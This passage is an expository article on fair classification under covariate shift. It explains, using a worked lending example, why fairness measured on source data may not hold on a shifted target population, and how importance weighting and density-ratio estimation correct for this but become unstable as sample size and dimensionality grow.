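# Fair classification under covariate shift: why importance weighting struggles without target labels

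## What is covariate shift, and how does it make a fair classifier unfair?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using measured characteristics. A bank's classifier, for example, uses an applicant's income, debts and credit history to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. Engineers usually build such rules by machine learning, which fits them to records of earlier cases with known outcomes. Fair classification is the part of machine learning that studies how such a rule treats different groups of people, such as women and men, and how to train one that treats them alike by some stated measure.

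Most fair classification methods assume that the people the classifier will judge come from the same population as the people in the records used to train it. Covariate shift is one way this assumption can fail. The mix of people changes, but the relation between a person's characteristics and the outcome stays the same. The standard correction, importance weighting, gives some old records more weight than others so that the records as a whole resemble the new population. This correction can be unstable with samples of ordinary size, and the problem is worse for fairness measures that depend on outcomes nobody has observed yet.

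### The data

The source distribution is the population that the labelled training data come from. Each record is a triple (x, a, y), where x is the person's covariates (the classifier's inputs), a is their group, and y is the true outcome, say 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. The target distribution is the population on which the classifier will be used, and the data from it consist only of pairs (x, a). Here, "target label" means the outcome of a person in the target population, though many papers on classification call the outcome itself the "target".

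*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem in this form. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) does too, and adds the difficulty that the unlabelled target sample is much smaller than the labelled source sample.

For example, a lender might train a classifier on past applicants. Then the economy changes, or the lender opens branches in another region, and different people start to apply. The lender knows a new applicant's income and sex on the day of the application, but won't know whether the applicant repays until months or years after the classifier has made its decision.

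Covariate shift is a precise assumption about such a change. In the notation of Rezaei and colleagues, both populations factor in the same way:

$$P_{\text{source}}(x, a, y) = P_{\text{source}}(x, a)\, P(y \mid x, a)$$

$$P_{\text{target}}(x, a, y) = P_{\text{target}}(x, a)\, P(y \mid x, a)$$

Under covariate shift, the joint distribution of covariates and group membership, P(X, A), may change between populations, but the probability of the outcome given both, P(Y | X, A), stays the same. Because this probability can depend on group membership, women and men with the same income may repay at different rates, as long as those rates are the same in both populations. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of two areas, one with fewer female loan applicants than the other, where applicants with the same full set of characteristics are equally likely to repay in either area. The assumption would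 fail if, for example, a recession made a given salary less secure, because P(Y | X, A) would then change too. Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, but the distribution of the covariates among people with a given outcome stays the same.

To make any use of the shared factor, a lender also needs overlap, the condition that every region that occurs in the target also occurs in the source:

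$$P_{\text{target}}(x, a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\text{source}}(x, a) > 0$$

If the source data include no self-employed people, assuming that they repay as often as before doesn't help, because their earlier repayment rate is unknown. The source must therefore include every kind of person who appears in the target, though it can also include kinds who don't. This condition applies within each group, so records of self-employed men do not cover self-employed women unless we assume that both repay at the same rate.

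### Three criteria, and which of them need the label

Write Ŷ for the classifier's prediction. The literature on this problem works mainly with three definitions of fairness between two groups. Demographic parity demands equal rates of positive predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity demands equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

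$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$$

Equalized odds demands this and equal false positive rates as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome Y, so a lender can check it on the target population by running the classifier on the unlabelled pairs and counting approvals in each group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both condition on Y, so the lender cannot check them directly without target labels.

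The two criteria that need the label, equalized odds and equal opportunity, have a stronger case than demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both to remedy demographic parity's defects. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. Where the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows. Hardt and colleagues point out that verifying their criteria requires only the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. The lender has a sample from that distribution for the source population, but its target data lack the outcome.

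Every probability in these formulas is defined over a particular population, which the usual notation leaves out. Whether a classifier satisfies equal opportunity therefore depends on the population, and it can be fair on the source but unfair on the target, or the reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and a single covariate X that is either 0 or 1. In both groups and both populations, 80% of people with x = 1 repay and 20% of people with x = 0 repay. The classifier approves everyone with x = 1 and refuses everyone with x = 0.

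In the source, half of each group has x = 1. Among 1,000 applicants from either group, 400 of the 500 with x = 1 would repay, as would 100 of the 500 with x = 0. The classifier approves 400 of the 500 who would repay, a true positive rate of 0.8, and 100 of the 500 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.2. These figures are the same for A and B, so the classifier satisfies all three criteria exactly.

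In the target, group A is unchanged, but only 30% of group B now has x = 1. Of 1,000 applicants from B, 300 have x = 1, and 240 of these would repay. Of the other 700, 140 would repay. The classifier approves 240 of the 380 who would repay, so its true positive rate for B is 0.63. It also approves 60 of the 620 who would default, so its false positive rate for B has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10.

| | Source, both groups | Target, group A | Target, group B |
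|---|---|---|---|
| Share with x = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share who would repay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier and P(Y | X, A) have not changed, yet a creditworthy member of group B now has a 63% chance of a loan, compared with 80% for a creditworthy member of group A. A group's true positive rate is an average over all its members who would repay. In group B, a larger share of those members now have x = 0, and the classifier refuses every applicant with x = 0.

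The bottom row of the table shows that accuracy stays at 80% whatever the mix, because the classifier is right about 80% of people at either value of x. The default rate among approved borrowers also stays at one in five. A lender who watched only these two numbers would see no change. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, imagines such a case. A credit model passes its fairness audit at launch, and the lender later serves a different regional mix of applicants. Overall accuracy holds steady, but the gap between the groups widens without triggering any alert.

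How bad can it get? If a share p of group B has x = 1 in the target, its true positive rate is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.3 this is 0.63, at p = 0.1 it is 0.31, and as p runs from 0 to 1 it takes every value between 0 and 1. All of these target populations satisfy covariate shift and overlap, and all are compatible with the same perfect result on the source, so passing a fairness test on source data guarantees nothing about fairness on the target. Failing the test doesn't guarantee unfairness on the target either, because swapping the two populations gives a classifier that fails on the source and passes on the target.

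Some shifts do not affect fairness. If B's share of the applicants doubled while the mix inside each group stayed the same, all three criteria would still hold, because each compares rates within groups. So a shortage of female applicants in one area, which Rezaei and colleagues use to explain covariate shift, would not by itself make a fair classifier unfair. In this example the criteria would also hold if both groups fell to 30% together, but only because the two groups have the same repayment rates at each x. The unfairness in the table arises because the mix changed inside one group and not the other, which Havaldar and colleagues call asymmetric covariate shift. They expect it where the training data cover one group thoroughly and another only in part, and give the example of small advertisers in data on advertising clicks. Under label shift, equalized odds would still have held, as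 Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*.

### Has anything unfair happened?

One might reply that the classifier has not become unfair, because the lender holds everyone to a single standard and an applicant from B with x = 1 does exactly as well as one from A. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue along these lines in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Error rates average over people far from the cut-off as well as people near it, so they change with a group's distribution of risk even when the standard stays fixed, a problem known as infra-marginality. In their example, prosecutors begin to enforce low-level drug laws in a way that falls mainly on black people, and courts release the new defendants before trial because they pose little risk of violence. This policy arguably hurts black people, but it lowers the false positive rate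 for black defendants, because courts needlessly detain the same number of people as before while the number who would not have reoffended has grown.

If we add 667 applicants with x = 0 to 1,000 source applicants from group B, the share with x = 1 drops to 30%. The counts of approved people stay the same, so both error rates fall because their denominators have grown.

This is a serious argument against using error rates as a standard of fairness, but it doesn't defend the source test. If differences in true positive rates mostly reflect the shape of the risk distribution, that was also true on the source, so the perfect score there was as poor a measure of fairness as the bad score on the target. Someone who does accept equal opportunity as the standard presumably cares about the people whose loans are at stake, who are the people in the target.

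### Shifts in real data

This example is artificial, with only one covariate, but the effect also occurs in practice. The evidence is clearer for some fairness criteria than for others.

Census data show how demographic parity can fail when a classifier is used on a new population. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, adjusted each to satisfy demographic parity by race in one US state, and then tested it in the others. The gap in positive prediction rates between racial groups varied considerably from state to state, and a classifier that satisfied demographic parity in the first state often violated it in others. P(Y | X, A) surely differs between states too, but that doesn't affect this result, because the rate at which a fixed classifier makes positive predictions depends only on the covariates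 of the people it is applied to. Apart from sampling noise, a change in the gap must therefore come from a change in covariates within groups.

Shifts over time did less harm than shifts between places. When Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the demographic parity gap hardly changed. However, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) reports that state-level classifiers lost accuracy and moved away from demographic parity over the same years. The two findings need not conflict, because the state-level test compared women and men while the national test compared racial groups, and a national average may hide changes within single states.

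For fairness criteria that depend on the label, the evidence comes from shifts that researchers constructed. Rezaei and colleagues drew source and target samples with different covariate distributions from a German credit dataset and tested two methods that equalize true positive rates between men and women on the source. The gap reopened on the target and generally grew with the size of the shift. Havaldar and colleagues ran a similar test on older census data with adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second model that predicts the group. Both the error and the violation of equalized odds rose as the shift increased from none to medium to extreme. These experiments establish that the failure happens to real methods on real covariates, but they don't measure how often shifts of that size occur.

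Auditors face a version of the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to look for possible biases and mitigate them. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the preceding year, but the pool of applicants can change a lot in that time. The threshold for passing an audit may also be wrong for a different population. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities and found that a threshold borrowed from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, when the intended rate was 5%. Setting a new threshold for each audited population brought the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

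### What a guarantee would require

A source test becomes informative once someone can say how far the target may differ from the source. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for demographic parity between two groups under covariate shift:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g (1-\beta_g)\, \mathrm{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

Here β is the group's rate of positive predictions on the source, and ω is the ratio of target to source density at x within the group, with its variance taken over the source. In the worked example, the ratio for group B is 0.6 at x = 1 and 1.4 at x = 0, its variance is 0.16, and β is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.20, which is exactly the gap that opened. On census data, for moves between states, Chen and colleagues found the bound useful only at some settings of the classifier's thresholds. Their bound for equal opportunity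 is less simple and depends on the highest and lowest true positive rates that each group could reach under the permitted shift. With no limit on the shift, the bound for two groups is 1, which is uninformative because two rates can never differ by more than 1.

The alternative is to train for the target from the start. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) formulates this task correctly as finding the available classifier with the lowest target error whose fairness gap on the target is at most some small ε. Constraining the source gap instead generally gives a different answer. Adapting the classifier for accuracy alone is not enough either. In the paper's simulated flu diagnosis task, clinics differed in how well they measured temperature and in how many children they saw. Dropping temperature from the inputs kept accuracy stable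 but increased the violation of equalized odds between age groups.

Adding a fairness constraint on the source then lowered it again on both the source and the target. This is one of the harmless cases, so it does not contradict the points above. Once temperature was removed, the clinics differed only in the share of each age group, and the mix within each group was the same at every clinic.

Singh and colleagues note that the task has no general solution without further assumptions. Covariate shift and overlap are strong assumptions of this kind. Under them, group B's true positive rate of 0.63 could be calculated without target labels, using the repayment rates at each x from the source data and the new share of people with x = 1 from the unlabelled target data. This is easy with one binary covariate, since each cell holds hundreds of people. A real lender has dozens of covariates and hardly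 any two applicants alike, so it has to get the same information from individual source records, each weighted by how common such a person is in the target.

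## How does importance weighting correct for covariate shift, and when is it needed?

An importance weight measures how much more common a kind of person is in the target than in the source:

$$w(x, a) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x, a)}{P_{\text{source}}(x, a)}$$

A record with weight 2 counts as two people, and one with weight 0.5 counts as half a person. In the worked example, group B's weights are 0.6 at x = 1 and 1.4 at x = 0, assuming B's share of all applicants stays the same. With these weights, the 400 source applicants from B who would repay and get a loan count as 240, and the 100 who would repay but don't get one count as 140. B's true positive rate in the target is therefore 240/380, or about 0.63, calculated using only source labels.

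### Why the weighted average is correct

Write h for a classifier and ℓ(h(x, a), y) for its loss on one person, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The source average of the weighted loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{source}}[w\,\ell] &= \sum_{x,a,y} P_{\text{source}}(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(x,a)}\,\ell(h(x,a),y) \\
&= \sum_{x,a,y} P_{\text{target}}(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a)\,\ell(h(x,a),y) \\
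&= E_{\text{target}}[\ell]
\end{aligned}$$

The source density cancels between the first line and the second. This requires overlap, because we cannot divide by zero. The last line requires covariate shift, because P(y | x, a) comes from the source and must also hold for the target. If repayment behaviour had changed as well, the weighted average would describe an imaginary population with the target's applicants and the source's repayment rates. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for continuous covariates, using integrals.

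Training then means finding the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on the n source records:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i, a_i)\,\ell(h(x_i, a_i), y_i)$$

Importance weighting for covariate shift goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which applied it to maximum likelihood estimation. Survey statisticians had already used a similar estimator to correct for differences between their respondents and the population.

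Choosing between models needs the same correction. Engineers usually choose by cross-validation: they hold out part of the data, train on the rest and measure the loss on the held-out part. Under covariate shift this measures the loss on the wrong population. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, weight the held-out losses too. With k held-out parts T₁, …, T_k, and h_j the classifier trained without part j, their estimate is

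$$\hat R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,a,y)\in T_j} w(x,a)\,\ell(h_j(x,a), y)$$

If each part is a single record, the average of this estimate over possible samples equals the expected target loss of a classifier trained on n − 1 records. The held-out record is not used to train h_j, so we can treat h_j as fixed and apply the identity above. This result holds for any loss and any kind of model, but the weights must be known.

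### Getting weights from unlabelled data

The weights w do not depend on the outcome y, so a lender can estimate them from unlabelled records alone. From here on, x stands for everything the lender knows about a person, including group membership.

The obvious way to estimate the ratio is to estimate the two densities separately and divide. A kernel density estimate, for instance, puts a small bump on each observed point and adds up the bumps. It relies on smooth densities, and the number of samples it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Dividing then turns a small error in a source density near zero into a large error in the ratio. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, also point out that the ratio can be much simpler than either density. Suppose the two populations of applicants have different income distributions, but the other covariates have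 the same distribution at each income. The ratio then depends only on income, but estimating each density accurately still requires accounting for every covariate.

Feng and Tian present a result of Kpotufe (2017) that puts a number on the problem. The estimator counts the target and source points within a set distance of x and divides one share by the other. If the ratio is smooth and has an upper bound, the average error shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

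$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}$$

where d is the number of covariates, n is the size of the smaller sample, and β, which is at most 1, measures smoothness. With β = 1 and one covariate, halving the error takes 8 times as much data. With ten covariates it takes about 4,000 times as much. In the setting of Havaldar and colleagues the smaller sample is the target one, so collecting more source records would not help. The exponent can be better than this if the covariates are strongly related to each other, because d can then be the smaller number of dimensions in which the data really vary.

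Kernel mean matching avoids densities altogether. It maps each person to a long list of features Φ(x), possibly an infinite one, and looks for weights that make the source's average features match the target's:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_{n_S}} \left\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} w_i\,\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T} \Phi(x'_j) \right\|^2, \quad 0 \le w_i \le B, \quad \left|\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i} w_i - 1\right| \le \varepsilon$$

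The features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people are. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, two distributions with the same average features are identical, so matching the averages exactly with unlimited data would give the true weights. The method assumes that no true weight exceeds the cap B. Because it yields weights only for the source records, there is no obvious way to choose the kernel's width by cross-validation.

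*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) bounds how much errors in these weights can harm a kernel-based predictor. The bound scales with the square root of B²/n_S + 1/n_T. It does not explicitly include the number of covariates, but it has another factor that becomes very large when two source records are nearly alike.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, introduced a method called KLIEP, which models the ratio itself as a sum of bumps centred on target points, with non-negative heights. It chooses the heights to solve

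$$\max_{\hat w} \; \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T} \log \hat w(x'_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} \hat w(x_i) = 1$$

The objective favours high weights where people in the target population are concentrated, and the constraint stops the weights from being high everywhere. The result is a function rather than a list of weights, so held-out target points can be used to choose the width of the bump-shaped functions that make it up. The convergence proof assumes that the true ratio is bounded above and stays above some positive number. Under these assumptions, the error can shrink at a rate close to n^(−1/2), but it shrinks more slowly if the family of bump-shaped functions is rich. Extra covariates can slow convergence by making that family richer.

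Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of the estimated ratio, averaged over the source. This seems to require the true ratio, but expanding the square removes it:

$$E_{\text{source}}\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = E_{\text{source}}[\hat w^2] - 2\,E_{\text{target}}[\hat w] + \text{constant}$$

The middle term uses the importance-weighting identity again, and the lender can compute both averages from unlabelled samples. With a fixed set of features, the sampling error grows with the number of features rather than exponentially with d, but the features limit which ratios the method can represent.

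The lender can also train a second classifier to tell source records from target records. If η(x) is the probability it gives that a record with covariates x comes from the target, Bayes' rule yields

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

The factor in front corrects for the sample sizes. With 10,000 source records and 500 target records, a kind of person who is equally common in both populations has η = 1/21. The odds are then 1/20, and the factor of 20 brings the weight to 1. The weight is very sensitive to η when η is near 1. With equal sample sizes, η = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and η = 0.99 gives 99. If the classifier is a logistic regression, the method assumes that the log of the ratio is a weighted sum of the chosen features. When that is true, the error grows with the number of coefficients.

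### How much the errors matter

Feng and Tian show that if the loss never exceeds C, errors in the weights add at most 2C times their average size to the target loss. This is a worst-case bound, and the experiments are more informative.

In the KLIEP paper, Sugiyama and colleagues drew 100 source points and 1,000 target points from normal distributions that differed only in the mean of one covariate. As they raised the number of covariates from 1 to 20, the error from estimating the two densities separately rose sharply. Methods that estimated the density ratio directly did better, provided their kernel widths were well chosen. The true ratio, exp(x₁ − ½), depends on only one covariate, so direct estimation should do better here.

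Better weights improved predictions only slightly. On nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 covariates, the average error with KLIEP was 0.95 times that of unweighted training. With kernel mean matching, the ratio ranged from 0.98 at the best of three reported kernel widths to 1.20 at the worst. Separate density estimates and logistic regression both had a ratio of 1.07, so on average they did worse than unweighted training.

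Poor results in these averages could come from bad weights or from the weighting method itself. Cortes and colleagues separated the two by including the true weights in their comparison. On all nine regression datasets they tested, each with an artificial sampling bias, average error was lower with the true weights than with no weights. It was also lower with weights based on simple counts within clusters of similar records. Kernel mean matching gave a higher error than no weights on four of the nine. On Californian house prices, the normalised error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. These conditions favoured weighting, because the researchers tried ten biases for each dataset and kept the one where true weights helped most.

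The bound for the counting method depends on how often the rarest training example occurs in the unlabelled data. A lender with only three self-employed women among its applicants therefore has poor weights for them, however many other applicants it has.

### Ratios with no upper bound

Most of these guarantees assume that the ratio has an upper bound, which is often false. In the KLIEP paper's simulation, the ratio exp(x₁ − ½) grows without limit as x₁ increases, so the paper's theory doesn't cover it.

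Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get around this by first estimating a different ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two populations:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + (1-\alpha)}, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

φ never exceeds 1/α, however large w becomes. The method estimates φ with kernels, caps the estimate just below 1/α, and solves for w. This also caps w, but that cap rises with the sample size, so in the limit it excludes no values of w.

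The theory replaces the upper bound with a condition on the tail, namely that the source average of w^m is finite for some m above 2. With n unlabelled records from each population, the error in w then shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac{4}{m}\right)}$$

where ι, at least ½, measures the smoothness of φ. The exponent is positive only if m is greater than 4, so for ratios with heavier tails the bound does not guarantee any improvement with more data. The number of covariates is absent here too, but that is because the smoothness condition absorbs it. With more covariates, a function typically has to be smoother to satisfy the same condition.

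The method may need a lot of unlabelled data. For n labelled records, Liu and colleagues require about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled ones from each population to guarantee that it learns a regression function of any smoothness almost as fast as it would with known weights. They require this many even when all moments of w are finite. Ignoring constants, a lender with 1,000 labelled records would need a million unlabelled ones at ι = ½ and about 32,000 at ι = 1. This condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that unlabelled data, such as text from the web, are often cheap. But a lender that has just opened in a new region has only as many target records as it has had applicants.

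Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose work Liu and colleagues review, estimate the logarithm of the ratio and assume that the ratio stays above some positive number. Unlike overlap, this assumption doesn't allow the source to contain people who never appear in the target.

### When the weights are unnecessary

Importance weighting is unnecessary if the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y | X, A). Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, which are also those with the lowest average log loss. The true parameters minimize expected log loss for every combination of X and A, and therefore for any mix of people. The same parameters are thus best for both the source and the target, and unweighted training will find them if the source data are varied enough to determine the parameters.

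Shimodaira showed that, with unlimited data, unweighted maximum likelihood is then the most precise of all the weighted versions. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. For a model with d parameters and n source records, once n is large enough, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

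$$\text{excess target loss} \;\le\; c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

The excess loss is how much the fitted model's log loss on the target exceeds the true model's, and c is a constant. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target. They measure how sharply the average log loss rises in each population as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S, divided by n, is roughly the variance of the estimated parameters. Multiplying by I_T converts errors in the parameters into losses on the target, and the trace Tr adds these up over all directions. The bound is large when the loss on the target depends heavily on parameters that the source data barely determine.

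With no shift, the two matrices cancel and the trace is d. Ge and colleagues also calculate the trace for linear regression when all covariates are normal and independent, with mean zero and unit variance in the source and mean α and variance σ² in the target. It equals ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten covariates, unchanged variance and a mean shift of length 3, the trace rises from 10 to 19, so the lender needs about twice as many records as without the shift. The density ratio in this example is unbounded, but this does not harm the estimator, which never uses it.

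A matching lower bound shows that no other method can do much better. For large n, every method has an expected excess loss of at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some true parameters. This holds even for a method that knows both covariate distributions exactly, so perfect weights would improve the result by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Weighting can make the result worse, since the corresponding bound for weighted maximum likelihood is never smaller in a well-specified model.

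The theorem from Ge and colleagues requires an invertible source information matrix and a single best fit, and a network with more parameters than records generally has neither. It therefore doesn't really support their argument that their setting is becoming more relevant because modern models are large enough to be approximately well-specified. The required sample size also grows quickly, reaching the order of d³ for linear regression under a large shift.

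### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that y = x² and the model is a straight line. If x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, the best line there is flat, at y = 1. If x has mean 2 and the same variance in the target, the best line there is y = 4x − 3. On the target, the flat line has a mean squared error of 34, while y = 4x − 3 has an error of 2. More source data will not help an unweighted fit, because it converges to the flat line. A weighted fit converges to y = 4x − 3.

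Shimodaira proved that, for misspecified models like this one, the density ratio is the best weight as the sample grows. Flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when a model built from smooth functions has to fit a relation with a jump. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of this kind, behaves like the straight line. It converges to the best approximation for the source without weights, and to the best one for the target with them. The more closely the model can approximate the truth, the less the two approximations differ.

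In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues tested this with 150 noisy points from a wavy curve. The source points lay mostly around x = 1, where the curve falls steeply, and the target points around x = 2, where it is rising again. They fitted straight lines with the weights raised to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), and chose the power by cross-validation. The mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Noise alone accounts for 0.0625, so weighted selection removed nearly all of the avoidable error.

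This result also shows why using a more complex model doesn't remove the need for weights. The KLIEP paper argues that a model that is too complex has a huge variance, so someone has to choose the right complexity, and ordinary cross-validation chooses it for the training population instead of the target population.

Weighting in misspecified models has weaker guarantees than unweighted training in well-specified ones. Ge and colleagues' bound for weighted maximum likelihood assumes that the density ratio is bounded above, and they prove the method optimal only for specially constructed cases.

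In fair classification, a model can be misspecified because it leaves out the protected attribute. Lenders are often not allowed to use sex as an input, and a model without it cannot represent P(Y | X, A) if women and men with the same x repay at different rates. Suppose that at some income 90% of group A and 60% of group B repay. If the groups are equally common at that income in the source, the overall repayment rate is 75%. If group A makes up only a fifth of applicants at that income in the target, the rate is 66%. A model that uses only income will learn 75% from unweighted source data, however flexible it is, but it will learn 66% if the weights depend on both income and group.

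## Why is weighted training unstable even when the weights are exact?

Even if the lender knows the exact weight of every source record, the weighted loss equals the target loss only on average over all the samples the lender might have drawn. The weighted loss in the one sample the lender has can be far from the target loss.

### The variance of a weighted average

Take a fixed classifier with target loss R, and let ℓ be its loss on one person, between 0 and 1. With n independent source records, the variance of the weighted average is

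$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left(E_{\text{source}}[w^2\ell^2] - R^2\right)$$

A plain average over n labelled target records would have variance (E_target[ℓ²] − R²)/n. The variance of the weighted source average has an extra factor of w inside the expectation, because the importance-weighting identity turns E_source[w²ℓ²] into E_target[wℓ²].

If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this term is R times the average weight of the target people whom the classifier gets wrong. Weighting therefore loses little precision if those people are common in the source, and a lot if they are rare there. They are probably more often rare, since a classifier tends to do worst where it had the least data.

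Because ℓ never exceeds 1, the variance is at most E_source[w²]/n. The numerator is the second moment of the weights, which equals E_target[w], the average weight of a person drawn from the target. In the worked example, Group B's weights of 0.6 and 1.4 have a second moment of 1.16.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, connect this number to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another:

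$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log E_{\text{source}}[w^\alpha], \qquad E_{\text{source}}[w^2] = e^{D_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w) = e^{D_2} - 1$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it never falls as α rises. As α approaches 1 it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log w over the target. As α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest weight.

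### Effective sample size

In practice people often divide the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by n. This introduces a small bias, but for large n the variance takes a convenient form, roughly E_source[w²(ℓ − R)²]/n. If the squared deviation (ℓ − R)² is unrelated to the weight among target people, this equals the second moment times the variance that n labelled target records would give. The n weighted records are then as precise as this many target records:

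$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{E_{\text{source}}[w^2]}, \qquad \text{estimated by } \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is the effective sample size. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove that its estimate divided by n converges to exp(−D₂) whenever the second moment is finite. In the worked example, 1,000 records from group B have an effective sample size of about 860.

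For a normally distributed covariate we can calculate the second moment exactly. Measure the covariate in standard deviations, and let it have mean 0 in the source, mean Δ in the target and the same variance in both. Then

$$w(x) = e^{\Delta x - \Delta^2/2}, \qquad E_{\text{source}}[w^2] = e^{\Delta^2}$$

The weights have no upper bound, but their second moment is finite for every Δ. It is 2.7 when the means are one standard deviation apart and 55 when they are two apart.

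When covariates are independent, the second moments of their weights multiply. Suppose twenty normally distributed covariates each have their mean shifted by half a standard deviation. The shift is hard to notice in any one covariate, because the source and target bell curves still share about 80% of their area. But the second moment of the combined weight is exp(20 × 0.25) = exp(5), or about 148, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 7. If group B had a hundred independent yes-or-no covariates, each changing as x does in the worked example, the second moment would be 1.16 to the power of 100, or about 2.8 million.

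Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a covariate never lowers the second moment of the weights, even if the covariate is unrelated to the outcome. In their simulation, every covariate shifted but the outcome depended only on the first. They trained decision trees on a million source records with the exact weights, and the error on the target grew as they added covariates. They chose decision trees because they are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant inputs, so most of the increase in error presumably came from the weights.

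They also tested ten real datasets, after adding columns of random noise to most of them. Estimated weights based on a few selected covariates did better than the true weights based on all covariates. The test favoured corrections for shift, because the researchers kept only the 75 simulations, out of 7,200, in which the shift did the most harm. They acknowledge that dropping an informative covariate may make P(Y | X) differ between the two populations.

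### Why a few people decide the fit

Training makes the problem worse, because the lender uses the noisy weighted loss to choose the model. In weighted least squares, the fitted values ŷ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\,h_i = 0$$

where h is the vector of inputs, including a constant. A record with weight 100 pulls on the fit as hard as 100 records with weight 1. In a real target sample those would be 100 different people, and their good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. In the weighted sample one person stands in for all of them, and if that person happened to default, the model treats it as 100 defaults.

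In the example with twenty covariates, the 1.3% of source records with weights above 12 account for half of the total weight.

For large samples there is an exact formula for the resulting noise. Shimodaira showed that the weighted estimates are approximately normal, and Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, work out the details for least squares with known weights. If θ* is the best linear fit for the target, then

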